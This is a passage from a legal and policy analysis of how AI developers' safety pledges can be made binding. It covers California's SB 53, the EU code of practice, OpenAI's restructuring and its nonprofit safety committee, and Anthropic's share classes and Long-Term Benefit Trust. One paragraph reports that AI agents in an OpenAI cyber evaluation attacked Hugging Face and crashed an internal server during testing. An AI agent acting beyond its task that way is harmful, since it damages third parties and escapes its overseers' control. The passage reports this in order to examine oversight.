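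Signatories write their own frameworks, as in California, but the code sets minimum contents. They must define in advance what level of risk they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that level. In most cases they must also let independent outsiders evaluate the model. They must send changes to their frameworks to the EU's AI Office within five business days. These requirements come fairly close to the sample pledge, and no signatory can remove them on its own. Developers still have some discretion over how much risk to accept, but the AI Office can challenge their choice.

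Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's largest penalty.

### Whether the state laws will last

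CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposed to state rules for frontier AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress had not overridden these laws by early December 2026. SB 53 would stop applying if Congress overrode it, and it already doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

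Developers could also challenge the laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. xAI has made this argument against a different California law, which requires summaries of training data. Sokhansanj's commentary on the case noted that similar arguments could be used against other transparency laws. A federal judge refused to block the training data law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)), and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A ruling for xAI would threaten the duty to publish a framework more than the ban on lying about one.

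### Changing the text instead of breaking it

SB 53 penalizes a developer for departing from its current framework, but lets the developer replace it with a weaker one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and change it as needed.

Suppose a developer's framework contains the sample pledge, and a new model crosses T on 1 March. The developer removes the pledge on 2 March and releases the model on 3 March. It has until 1 April to publish the new framework and its reasons. The attorney general could argue that the published version still bound the company on 3 March, but the developer could avoid that argument by publishing the new version before the release. The law requires a justification but not a good one, so "Our competitors have released similar models" would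 probably be enough.

A developer that wanted to bind itself to its pledge could use the same law to close this gap. The law requires the developer to describe in its framework how it will make updates, and to comply with that framework. The developer could therefore write that no weakening takes effect until six months after publication, that none applies to a model already in training, and that changes to this rule must follow it too. An amendment on 2 March would then be a violation. Nobody has tested this in court, and the penalty might be too small to matter, but a state official could enforce a promise that the developer could otherwise easily rewrite.

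### Whether the laws make companies promise less

A law that penalises broken promises gives companies a reason to make fewer promises. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is unlikely to have much effect by itself, since a model earning $1 billion a month would bring in that much in about 43 minutes. Companies have more to fear from investigations, subpoenas and lawsuits, but their lawyers can reduce the risk of all three by replacing "will" with "aim to". Raising the penalty would discourage breaches, but it would also give a company that expected to reach its threshold soon more reason to leave the pledge out.

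Anthropic's conduct is some evidence that legal liability discourages promises. Williams and Freund note that the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its better-known RSP, to meet its legal duties. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, it dropped the RSP's promise to pause. The timing fits the theory, but Anthropic attributed the change to competition and had been loosening the policy since 2024. Google had already abandoned its weapons pledge more than seven months before SB 53 became law.

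So far, the laws seem to have led at least one developer to put its legally required promises in one document and its more ambitious ones in another. This may not keep the ambitious promises from being legally enforceable. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that a voluntary policy is a framework whatever its title. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents regardless.

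Legislators can limit the incentive to promise less by setting a minimum that applies whatever developers promise, as the EU code does. Companies may then promise little beyond the minimum, but the public no longer depends on them to volunteer the most important terms.

### The four tests

The table applies to a developer that has published the sample pledge and, for the last two columns, included it in the framework the law requires.

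| Test | Deception law | Securities law | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the pledge? | The developer, except perhaps for customers already committed | The developer | The developer, if it publishes its reasons | The developer, but not below the code's minimum |
| Who can see a breach? | Mostly insiders, until an official investigates | Investors, if a filing or a lawsuit reveals it | Readers of the release report, and protected whistleblowers | The AI Office, and often outside evaluators |
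| Who can enforce it? | The FTC, or a state under its own law | Investors who lost money, and the federal securities regulator | California's attorney general | The European Commission |
| What does a breach cost? | An order, and larger penalties for disobeying it | Investors' losses, if the share price fell | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of turnover, or loss of the EU market |

SB 53 improves the pledge most on the second test. Its effect on the third depends on one elected official, the state attorney general. *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Hu, Dastin and Cherney, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta's office was building an AI oversight unit by February 2026. He may therefore be better prepared than the overstretched attorneys general whom Tallarita described, but a successor could have other priorities. The EU code is the only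 one of the four that does much for the first test, and the only one with a penalty that might exceed the gain from releasing a model early.

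## Charters, public benefit corporations and attorneys general

A developer can replace the policy that SB 53 requires it to follow, so one that wants to make a firmer promise may put it in its charter. In company law, a charter is the certificate of incorporation, which ranks above a corporation's bylaws and policies. Directors must obey it, and a court can set aside any action they take that breaches it. The OpenAI Charter is a different kind of document, a statement of principles on a website.

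### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that developers close to AGI would race each other and leave no time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

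The trigger specifies a probability and a period, but OpenAI decides whether it has been met. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates and former OpenAI staff, Sam Altman expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he was right, a rival six months behind would also have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could still say that the rival wasn't ahead, or that the rival's values or safety record fell short, and no outsider could overrule it.

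OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited this clause and the cap on investors' returns as ways the company had tied its incentives to a good outcome. The cap ended in 2025. In April 2026, Altman published new principles that focused more on the present (heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026)). They omit the promise to step aside for a rival, according to a comparison on index.vn. The 2018 Charter was still on the website in September, so OpenAI had not withdrawn the promise.

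### What craigslist's owners could not do

An ordinary company that puts its mission ahead of profit may have trouble defending that choice in court. Craigslist, a classified advertising website, ran most ads for free. In 2004, the auction company eBay bought 28.4% of its shares, and founder Craig Newmark and chief executive James Buckmaster owned the rest. After eBay launched a competing site in 2007, Newmark and Buckmaster changed the terms of board seats so that eBay could no longer elect a director alone, and issued new shares that diluted eBay's stake. They also adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would let other shareholders buy cheap new shares if anyone acquired too many.

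The two men argued that the pill protected craigslist's culture of public service, including from a buyer who might take control after their deaths. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) cancelled the pill and the share issue but let the board terms stand. He held that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders and can't defend a culture for reasons unrelated to that value. Morris James' *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark* (2010) concludes that founders who want to run a company "as a hobby" shouldn't take money from investors who don't share their aims.

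The ruling is narrower than this lesson suggests. Chandler was reviewing defences aimed at a minority shareholder, which Delaware courts examine closely, and he didn't order craigslist to charge for its listings. Courts usually defer to directors' ordinary business decisions, so the board of an ordinary AI company could delay a model and explain that a disaster would ruin the company. It would face more legal risk if it said openly that the delay was for the public's sake and would cost shareholders $10 billion they would never get back. The company's mission protects directors least when keeping a safety promise would only lose shareholders money.

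### What a public benefit corporation changes

Delaware created a new form of company in August 2013 to deal with this problem (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020), in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*). A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its certificate. Under Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024), its directors must balance three things:

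1. the stockholders' financial interests,
2. the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and
3. the public benefit named in the certificate.

The board of a PBC can therefore admit that a pause will reduce profits. But the statute does not require the board to pause. It sets no weights for the three interests, and it protects a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not act irrationally. Suppose a pause would cost stockholders $10 million and spare the public $40 million in harm. The statute would protect a board that paused and, very probably, a board that released the model after carefully discussing both figures.

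Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so a citizen endangered by a model can't sue over the balance. Only stockholders can, and Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People with that much invested will often want less caution.

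A PBC can also give up its PBC status. Delaware once required two-thirds of the outstanding shares to approve this, and Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists a section on the "votes required" for certain amendments and mergers. The state repealed the special vote in 2020. The board and an ordinary majority of the shares can now remove the public purpose, unless the certificate sets a higher threshold. Without such a threshold, a founder with 40% of the votes can no longer block the change.

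### Two purpose clauses

Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation stated its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, up to 2024, replaced those words with "for the long term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found the change in copies that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state. The purpose of OpenAI's company is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

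OpenAI's clause describes a result that OpenAI doesn't have to produce itself, so the company could serve this purpose by helping a competitor, as its Charter promises. Anthropic's clause describes an activity, so a board that stopped developing AI altogether would find it harder to say it was pursuing the stated purpose. The word "responsibly" does give critics something to argue about at each release. Neither clause mentions a threshold, a test or a pause.

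In its tax filing for 2024, OpenAI cut its mission statement down to the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*). Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the loss of the word "safely" with the restructuring. The cut shows what OpenAI chose to emphasise, but rewording a tax filing doesn't amend a certificate of incorporation. In 2025, Delaware's attorney general still described the mission as including AGI's "safe development and distribution".

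### Why two attorneys general could bargain

From 2019, a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled OpenAI's business and had to put its charitable mission first. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that would run its own affairs, while the nonprofit gave money to causes such as health and education. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* objected that the charitable purpose depended on the nonprofit's control, which the plan would remove. The plan would also have removed most of the state's oversight, because attorneys general supervise charities and can oversee a company only through the charity that controls it.

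In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review of OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2024 and hired a bank, Moelis, to value the deal. She and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, and OpenAI agreed in May 2025.

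The attorneys general had unusual bargaining power because OpenAI wanted to close a large transaction and they could have sued to stop it. Nobody has the same power over Anthropic, which has no controlling charity and relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and employees held 47%, according to Murray and Andhov. Jennings stated that she did not object, and Bonta signed an agreement, published as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The two states' terms largely match. The table describes the main safety terms and how they can change under California's agreement.

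| Term | Whom it binds | How it could end or change |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The nonprofit and the company | It lasts while the nonprofit holds its special "Class N" shares, which its board may give up |
| On safety and security, directors consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests | The company's directors, through its certificate | The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend the relevant article |
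| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The company, through a contract with the nonprofit | The nonprofit must warn California before any material change to the committee's authority |
| The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's | The nonprofit and the company | No end date |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | The nonprofit | Due within a year, with no end date |
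| The company publishes the OpenAI Charter | The company, through the nonprofit | No end date, and no rule on whether OpenAI may edit the Charter |
| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | The company, through the nonprofit | No end date |

The second term replaces the balancing that Delaware law would otherwise require. If a pause would cost stockholders money, a director of an ordinary PBC must weigh that loss, while a director of OpenAI must disregard it. But the term covers only "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not publicly explained the limits of that phrase. It might not include lobbying against a safety law, for example.

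The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under most safety frameworks, management can avoid a restriction by raising a threshold, but doing so here wouldn't remove the committee's power. In Hart's terms, the committee holds a residual control right over releases. Its approval right depends on a contract and a 2024 board resolution, neither of which OpenAI had published as of September 2026.

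The promise to stop and assist gained a little legal support. Jennings's office says the company will use the Charter's principles to pursue its mission, while California's text requires the company to publish them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate, and the certificate doesn't include it. An attorney general trying to enforce the promise would also have to show that a rival had met OpenAI's vague conditions.

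### Changing the terms, and breaking them

Neither side can end the California agreement without the other's written consent, which is a large improvement on a safety policy that a board can quickly replace. But some of the terms include ways out that don't require ending the agreement. For example, the nonprofit would lose control of the company if it gave up its Class N shares.

The state's main protection against such exits is that the nonprofit must notify Bonta's office at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the rights of its special shares. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study the plan, but it has no veto and would have to persuade a court to stop the change. The notice requirement doesn't expressly cover the clause that makes directors ignore profit on safety questions, so OpenAI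 might argue that it could amend that clause without 21 days' notice. Delaware separately requires notice of significant governance changes, which would probably include such an amendment.

Only the nonprofit and the attorney general are parties to the California agreement. If the company broke a term, the state would have to pursue the nonprofit for failing to use its control, or rely on other laws against the company. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fine and doesn't provide for undoing the restructuring, so Bonta would have to ask a judge for an order. His decision not to object was conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate information, so he could also argue that it no longer held if the information was inaccurate.

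Charity law gives both states a second route, because the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the mission and the public. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could sue them for keeping company directors who undermined the mission, or for allowing a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. A claim over a dangerous release would be hard to prove, because a committee that had read the test results and approved the release in good faith would have a strong defence even if its decision turned out to be wrong.

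### Who controls whom

Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reported experts' concerns about several ways the company could end up making the decisions.

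The most serious problem is that almost the same people sit on both boards. At the time of the restructuring, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. When the nonprofit's directors decide whether to remove the company's directors, they are mostly deciding whether to remove themselves. California requires them to take annual training on their two sets of duties, which may clear up confusion about those duties but won't make a director less loyal to the business.

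The Foundation's financial interest complicates this further. In the earlier example of a pause that costs a company 10, the Foundation would bear 2.6 through its 26% stake. It will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which valued the company at $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. The directors wouldn't keep the money, but they might persuade themselves that a release would pay for more cures.

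Stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In October 2025, investors other than the Foundation held 74% of the shares, so removing a director without the Foundation's support would have taken about nine-tenths of those shares. The Foundation would also choose the replacements. The vote is therefore a weak threat, but a director who expected to lose a seat over an unpopular pause might still hesitate to support one.

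When nonprofits, unions and foundations asked Bonta to intervene in April 2025, before the deal, OpenAI replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that their petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. After the deal, OpenAI said that talks with the two offices had led to several changes that left both it and the public better off (MLex's *OpenAI announces public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC* (2025)). Even Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though worse than the structure it replaced.

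### The first year

The best evidence for OpenAI's side is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's suit. He said that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. This contradicts the claim that the committee never acts. But outsiders don't know how long the delays lasted or what they cost, so they can't tell whether the committee could hold back a flagship model for three months while a rival was selling a better one.

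The attack on Hugging Face that July was a harder test. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The committee's authority covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it covered these decisions. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation, but has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The right to stop a release does little good if the harm happens during testing and the committee hears about it afterwards.

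Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit's committee consists of part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark doesn't prove that the nonprofit has neglected its oversight. OpenAI had appointed two directors in July, but they joined both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. OpenAI had not yet named the second independent nonprofit director, due by late October.

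### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 but said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By December, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was seeking private funding at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

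A listing would greatly widen the group that can sue over the balancing duty. While OpenAI is private, plaintiffs need shares worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation that O'Brien reports. If it were listed, they would need only $2 million worth, which 200 people with $10,000 each could supply. Investors who wanted faster growth would gain the same right. On safety decisions, directors could answer them by pointing to the clause that requires directors to ignore stockholders' interests, a defense that Newmark and Buckmaster lacked against eBay. Anyone buying shares could have read that clause beforehand.

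None of the terms of California's agreement end when OpenAI lists its shares. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to create most new kinds of share that carry a vote on directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's appointment powers and the committee's contract will survive the listing. The greater risk may be that directors come under pressure because the share price falls every time they delay a model.

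### The four tests

The sample pledge would be little stronger in the OpenAI Charter than in a blog post. An ordinary public benefit corporation's purpose clause would help only indirectly, by protecting directors who chose to keep the pledge. Suppose instead that OpenAI wrote the pledge, without an exit clause, into its company's certificate of incorporation and its agreement with California.

The company could not then change the pledge alone. It would need California's written consent to drop the pledge from the agreement and, if the pledge were also in the certificate's protected article, the nonprofit's approval to amend the certificate. Of the private promises considered so far, this one does best on the first test. The nonprofit's approval would mean more if different people sat on its board.

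On the second test, Kolter receives the same safety information as the company's directors, and California can question senior executives every quarter. Both still depend on what management tells them. The public would learn of a breach from an annual report, a leak or a disaster.

Two elected attorneys general could enforce the pledge with the help of experts, whom the nonprofit would have to pay for in some cases. This partly addresses Tallarita's complaint that attorneys general lack the staff to police nonprofits. Members of the public could only ask the two attorneys general to act.

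A breach would carry no fixed penalty, but a judge could order the company to withhold the model if the state sued in time. A developer with no controlling nonprofit could offer a state the same contract, but it would have little reason to unless it needed the state's approval for something else.

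## Provisions made hard to change: supermajorities, special shares and trusts

OpenAI accepted California's terms because it needed the state's cooperation. A developer under no such pressure can still make a promise hard to withdraw by writing it into its own rules and giving other people a say over any change. Lawyers use the term "entrenched provision" for a rule that is deliberately harder to change than ordinary company rules. Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, relies on several of these provisions, but they protect the people who run the company far better than they protect anything it has promised.

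### What Delaware law allows

A Delaware company can normally amend its certificate of incorporation if the board proposes a change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. The company can raise that threshold to, say, 80%, and Delaware law then requires an 80% vote to lower it. With an 80% threshold, anyone with just over 20% of the votes can block a change.

Delaware also gives each class of shares a separate vote on amendments that would harm that class's rights. A company can therefore create a class of one share, attach a special power to it and give it to an outsider. The US government demanded such a "golden share" in United States Steel in 2025 before it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. That September, the government reportedly used the share to stop the company from idling a mill in Granite City, Illinois. The Youngstown steelworkers had no such power when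 United States Steel closed their mills.

The holder of a special share may die or sell it, so a company may prefer to give the share to a trust. Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue trustees for neglecting their duties. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so its founding document has to name someone to enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust that the company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough can enforce, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design it. The trust exists to serve humanity's long-term benefit, but nobody outside the company and its investors has a clear right to challenge the trustees if they do nothing.

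A board can also sign a contract that requires a stockholder's consent to certain decisions. Moelis, an investment bank, signed one with its founder in 2014. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023, and in February 2024 a Delaware judge struck down the founder's consent rights because state law makes the board responsible for running the company. Many companies had similar agreements, and the legislature acted within months. Senate Bill 313 added section 122(18) to the state's company law, which allows boards to give stockholders such rights by contract (Saul Ewing, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*).

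The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision on 20 January 2026. Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* explains that the judges considered the consent rights at most voidable, not void. People can challenge a void term at any time but must challenge a voidable one promptly, and the pension fund had waited about nine years. The judges did not decide whether the consent rights were valid, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points out that they also did not address the substance of the new section.

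A developer could use section 122(18) to sell one share to a safety organisation and promise not to release a model above T without that organisation's consent. The contract could do only what the certificate of incorporation could lawfully do, and the directors would keep their usual duties to the company. But investors who objected to the contract would have to sue quickly. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make such challenges harder in practice. The deadline for suing would therefore protect the promise, although a deadline defeated Musk's attempt to enforce OpenAI's mission. The contract's weak point is that the developer and the safety organisation could agree to cancel it without anyone else's consent.

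### Why no provision is permanent

No company can make a rule completely unchangeable, because everyone whose consent is required can agree to drop it. A company can also escape a rule by merging into another company with a different certificate, unless the protected vote covers mergers as well. Lawyers try to prevent this with phrases such as "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Because of those words, the preferred stockholders of a company called Avatex were entitled in 1998 to vote on a merger that would have eliminated their rights.

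The legislature can change company law for existing companies, as Delaware did in 2020 when it repealed the special vote requirement that had protected public benefit corporations. A certificate of incorporation also doesn't bind the company's employees. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft in November 2023, and no provision in any document could have made them stay.

A developer can still choose how many people must agree before a promise changes, how different their interests are, and how long the change takes. A rule is hardly entrenched if changing it requires only the consent of the founders and of their own company.

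### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic published its share structure when it filed for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
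| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The LTBT | The election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

Class F is new, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve it. The single Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares combined, however many Anthropic issues. In the filing, Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company", a status that exempts it from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations.

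The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their share of the equity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts their holdings at about 240 million Class A shares each. He also reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which implies that it has about 17 billion shares and that the founders together own about a tenth of them. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with half the votes and about 2% of the shares.

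This could make them more willing to keep a costly promise. In the earlier example, where a pause cost the company 10, managers who owned a tenth of the shares lost 1, while founders with 2% would lose only 0.2. But 2% is still worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, and founders may care more about winning the race than about money.

If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days. Until then, two of the last three founders could control a majority of the general vote.

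KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, describes Anthropic's plan for the board to then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. If the trust had also lost its special share, a hostile buyer who won every vote would need two annual elections to take over the board. While the trust keeps its share, such a buyer could win only the minority of seats that the trust doesn't fill.

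### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's share has no end date. The trust has five seats, and its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Four trustees were in office in October, including Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. The trustees elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy.

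From the beginning, Anthropic gave stockholders a way to change the trust without the trustees' consent. It called the arrangement an experiment and said the required supermajority would rise as the company gained experience and the stakes grew. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one route required 75% of the relevant votes until November 2025. The threshold then rose to 85%, according to a separate Longterm Wiki entry. Another route depended on the founders' shares.

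*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines companies where self-appointed guardians of a mission can overrule investors. It finds only one precedent for OpenAI and Anthropic, the board of Ben & Jerry's. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks Anthropic's version is workable because of the stockholders' power, which he calls a "kill switch". If investors strongly object to something, he told Fortune, "I expect the guardians will back off" (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

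That is a good argument that the trust won't wreck the company. It is also a reason to doubt that the trustees would defend an expensive safety promise, since investors would object more the more it cost them. Fried was judging how likely the structure is to collapse, and the trustees could prevent a collapse by yielding to investors.

His analysis predates the founders' 50.1% of the general vote, which prevents public investors from reaching even a simple majority by themselves. If Anthropic applied the old 85% threshold to all the votes in its new structure, the founders would need the support of holders of about 70% of the Class A votes ((85 − 50.1) / 49.9) to use the switch, and the other investors could not use it without the founders.

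Employees now also have a say in whether the trust can be overruled. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI who went through the filing in detail, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. The employees' vote is a real check if the founders want to abolish the trust for bad reasons and the staff disagree, but a much weaker one if the trust wants to hold back a model against the founders' wishes. The staff work for the founders and own shares that a pause would make less valuable, and at OpenAI in 2023 the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

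Anthropic's certificate of incorporation protects the trust better than the trust's own rules do. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found that under the version in force before the listing, stockholders could not convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent, and inferred that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The earlier *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reached a similar view but noted that the trust would have little time to react to a takeover, because the company had to give it five days' notice before a sale of shares carrying half the votes.

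### Protecting people is not protecting a promise

These provisions determine who governs Anthropic, but not what those people must do about a dangerous model. The board can still rewrite the company's Responsible Scaling Policy without the trust's consent.

The events of 2026 show how different the two kinds of protection are. Anthropic removed its promise to pause on 24 February. On 14 April, it announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board for the first time. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and by 7 October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break ties. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority of the board.

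Even with a full majority, the trustees might have found Anthropic's reasons convincing and accepted the new policy. But anyone who thought in 2023 that the trust protected the pause was mistaken, because the trust had only indirect power over the policy. It could choose directors who cared about the promise and replace them if they voted to weaken it, but replacing them would have been an extreme response to a decision the company had explained at length.

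Protecting a company's leaders has some advantages over protecting a promise. The founders' majority prevents shareholders from voting to punish Amodei for the pause in new releases he announced on 30 November, eleven days after the listing. A rule written in 2023 would probably have fitted the situation less well. An abstract on LexBlog draws a similar lesson from Anthropic's confrontation with the Pentagon in February 2026. It argues that OpenAI had the most elaborate protections for its mission but did not visibly resist the government's demands, whereas Anthropic had fewer protections but a leader willing to bear the consequences of resisting.

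This is only one episode, and the two companies differed in other ways. It also suggests why the arrangement is fragile. If Anthropic's restraint depends on its founders' characters, outsiders have to judge those characters, and no certificate can ensure that the founders' successors will share them.

### The case for the trust, and doubts about it

Anthropic argues that the trust is needed because directors chosen by investors tend to favour investors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that it wanted directors with the right incentives "at key junctures", when the consequences would reach far beyond the company. It therefore made sure that the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. It also keeps them off the company's board, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit and company boards overlap almost completely. An exception at OpenAI is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano,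 who joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote.

Anthropic says the ways of changing the structure "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone who didn't share the mission obtained the trust's special share, other provisions would still require directors to follow the company's public benefit purpose. That protection is limited, because the purpose allows directors to balance safety against profit.

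Critics have focused on secrecy and on the choice of trustees. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article that appeared four days before the public filing, described an opaque trust that could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Outsiders who don't know what it takes to remove the trustees can't tell how much pressure the trustees could withstand, so the trust adds less credibility to Anthropic's promises than its actual terms might justify.

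Kevin Frazier, who directs the University of Texas law school's programme on AI, admires the experiment but calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, that the founders' role in picking the first trustees could help to preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He also found no explicit rule in the prospectus that gives the board the decision on whether to release a dangerous model. If management makes that decision, trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule management before the launch.

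Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds in economics, health, national security and physics give this some support. But a trustee doesn't need to be a machine-learning researcher to ask whether the company has kept its word, and independence and access to the facts may matter more.

### Companies owned by foundations

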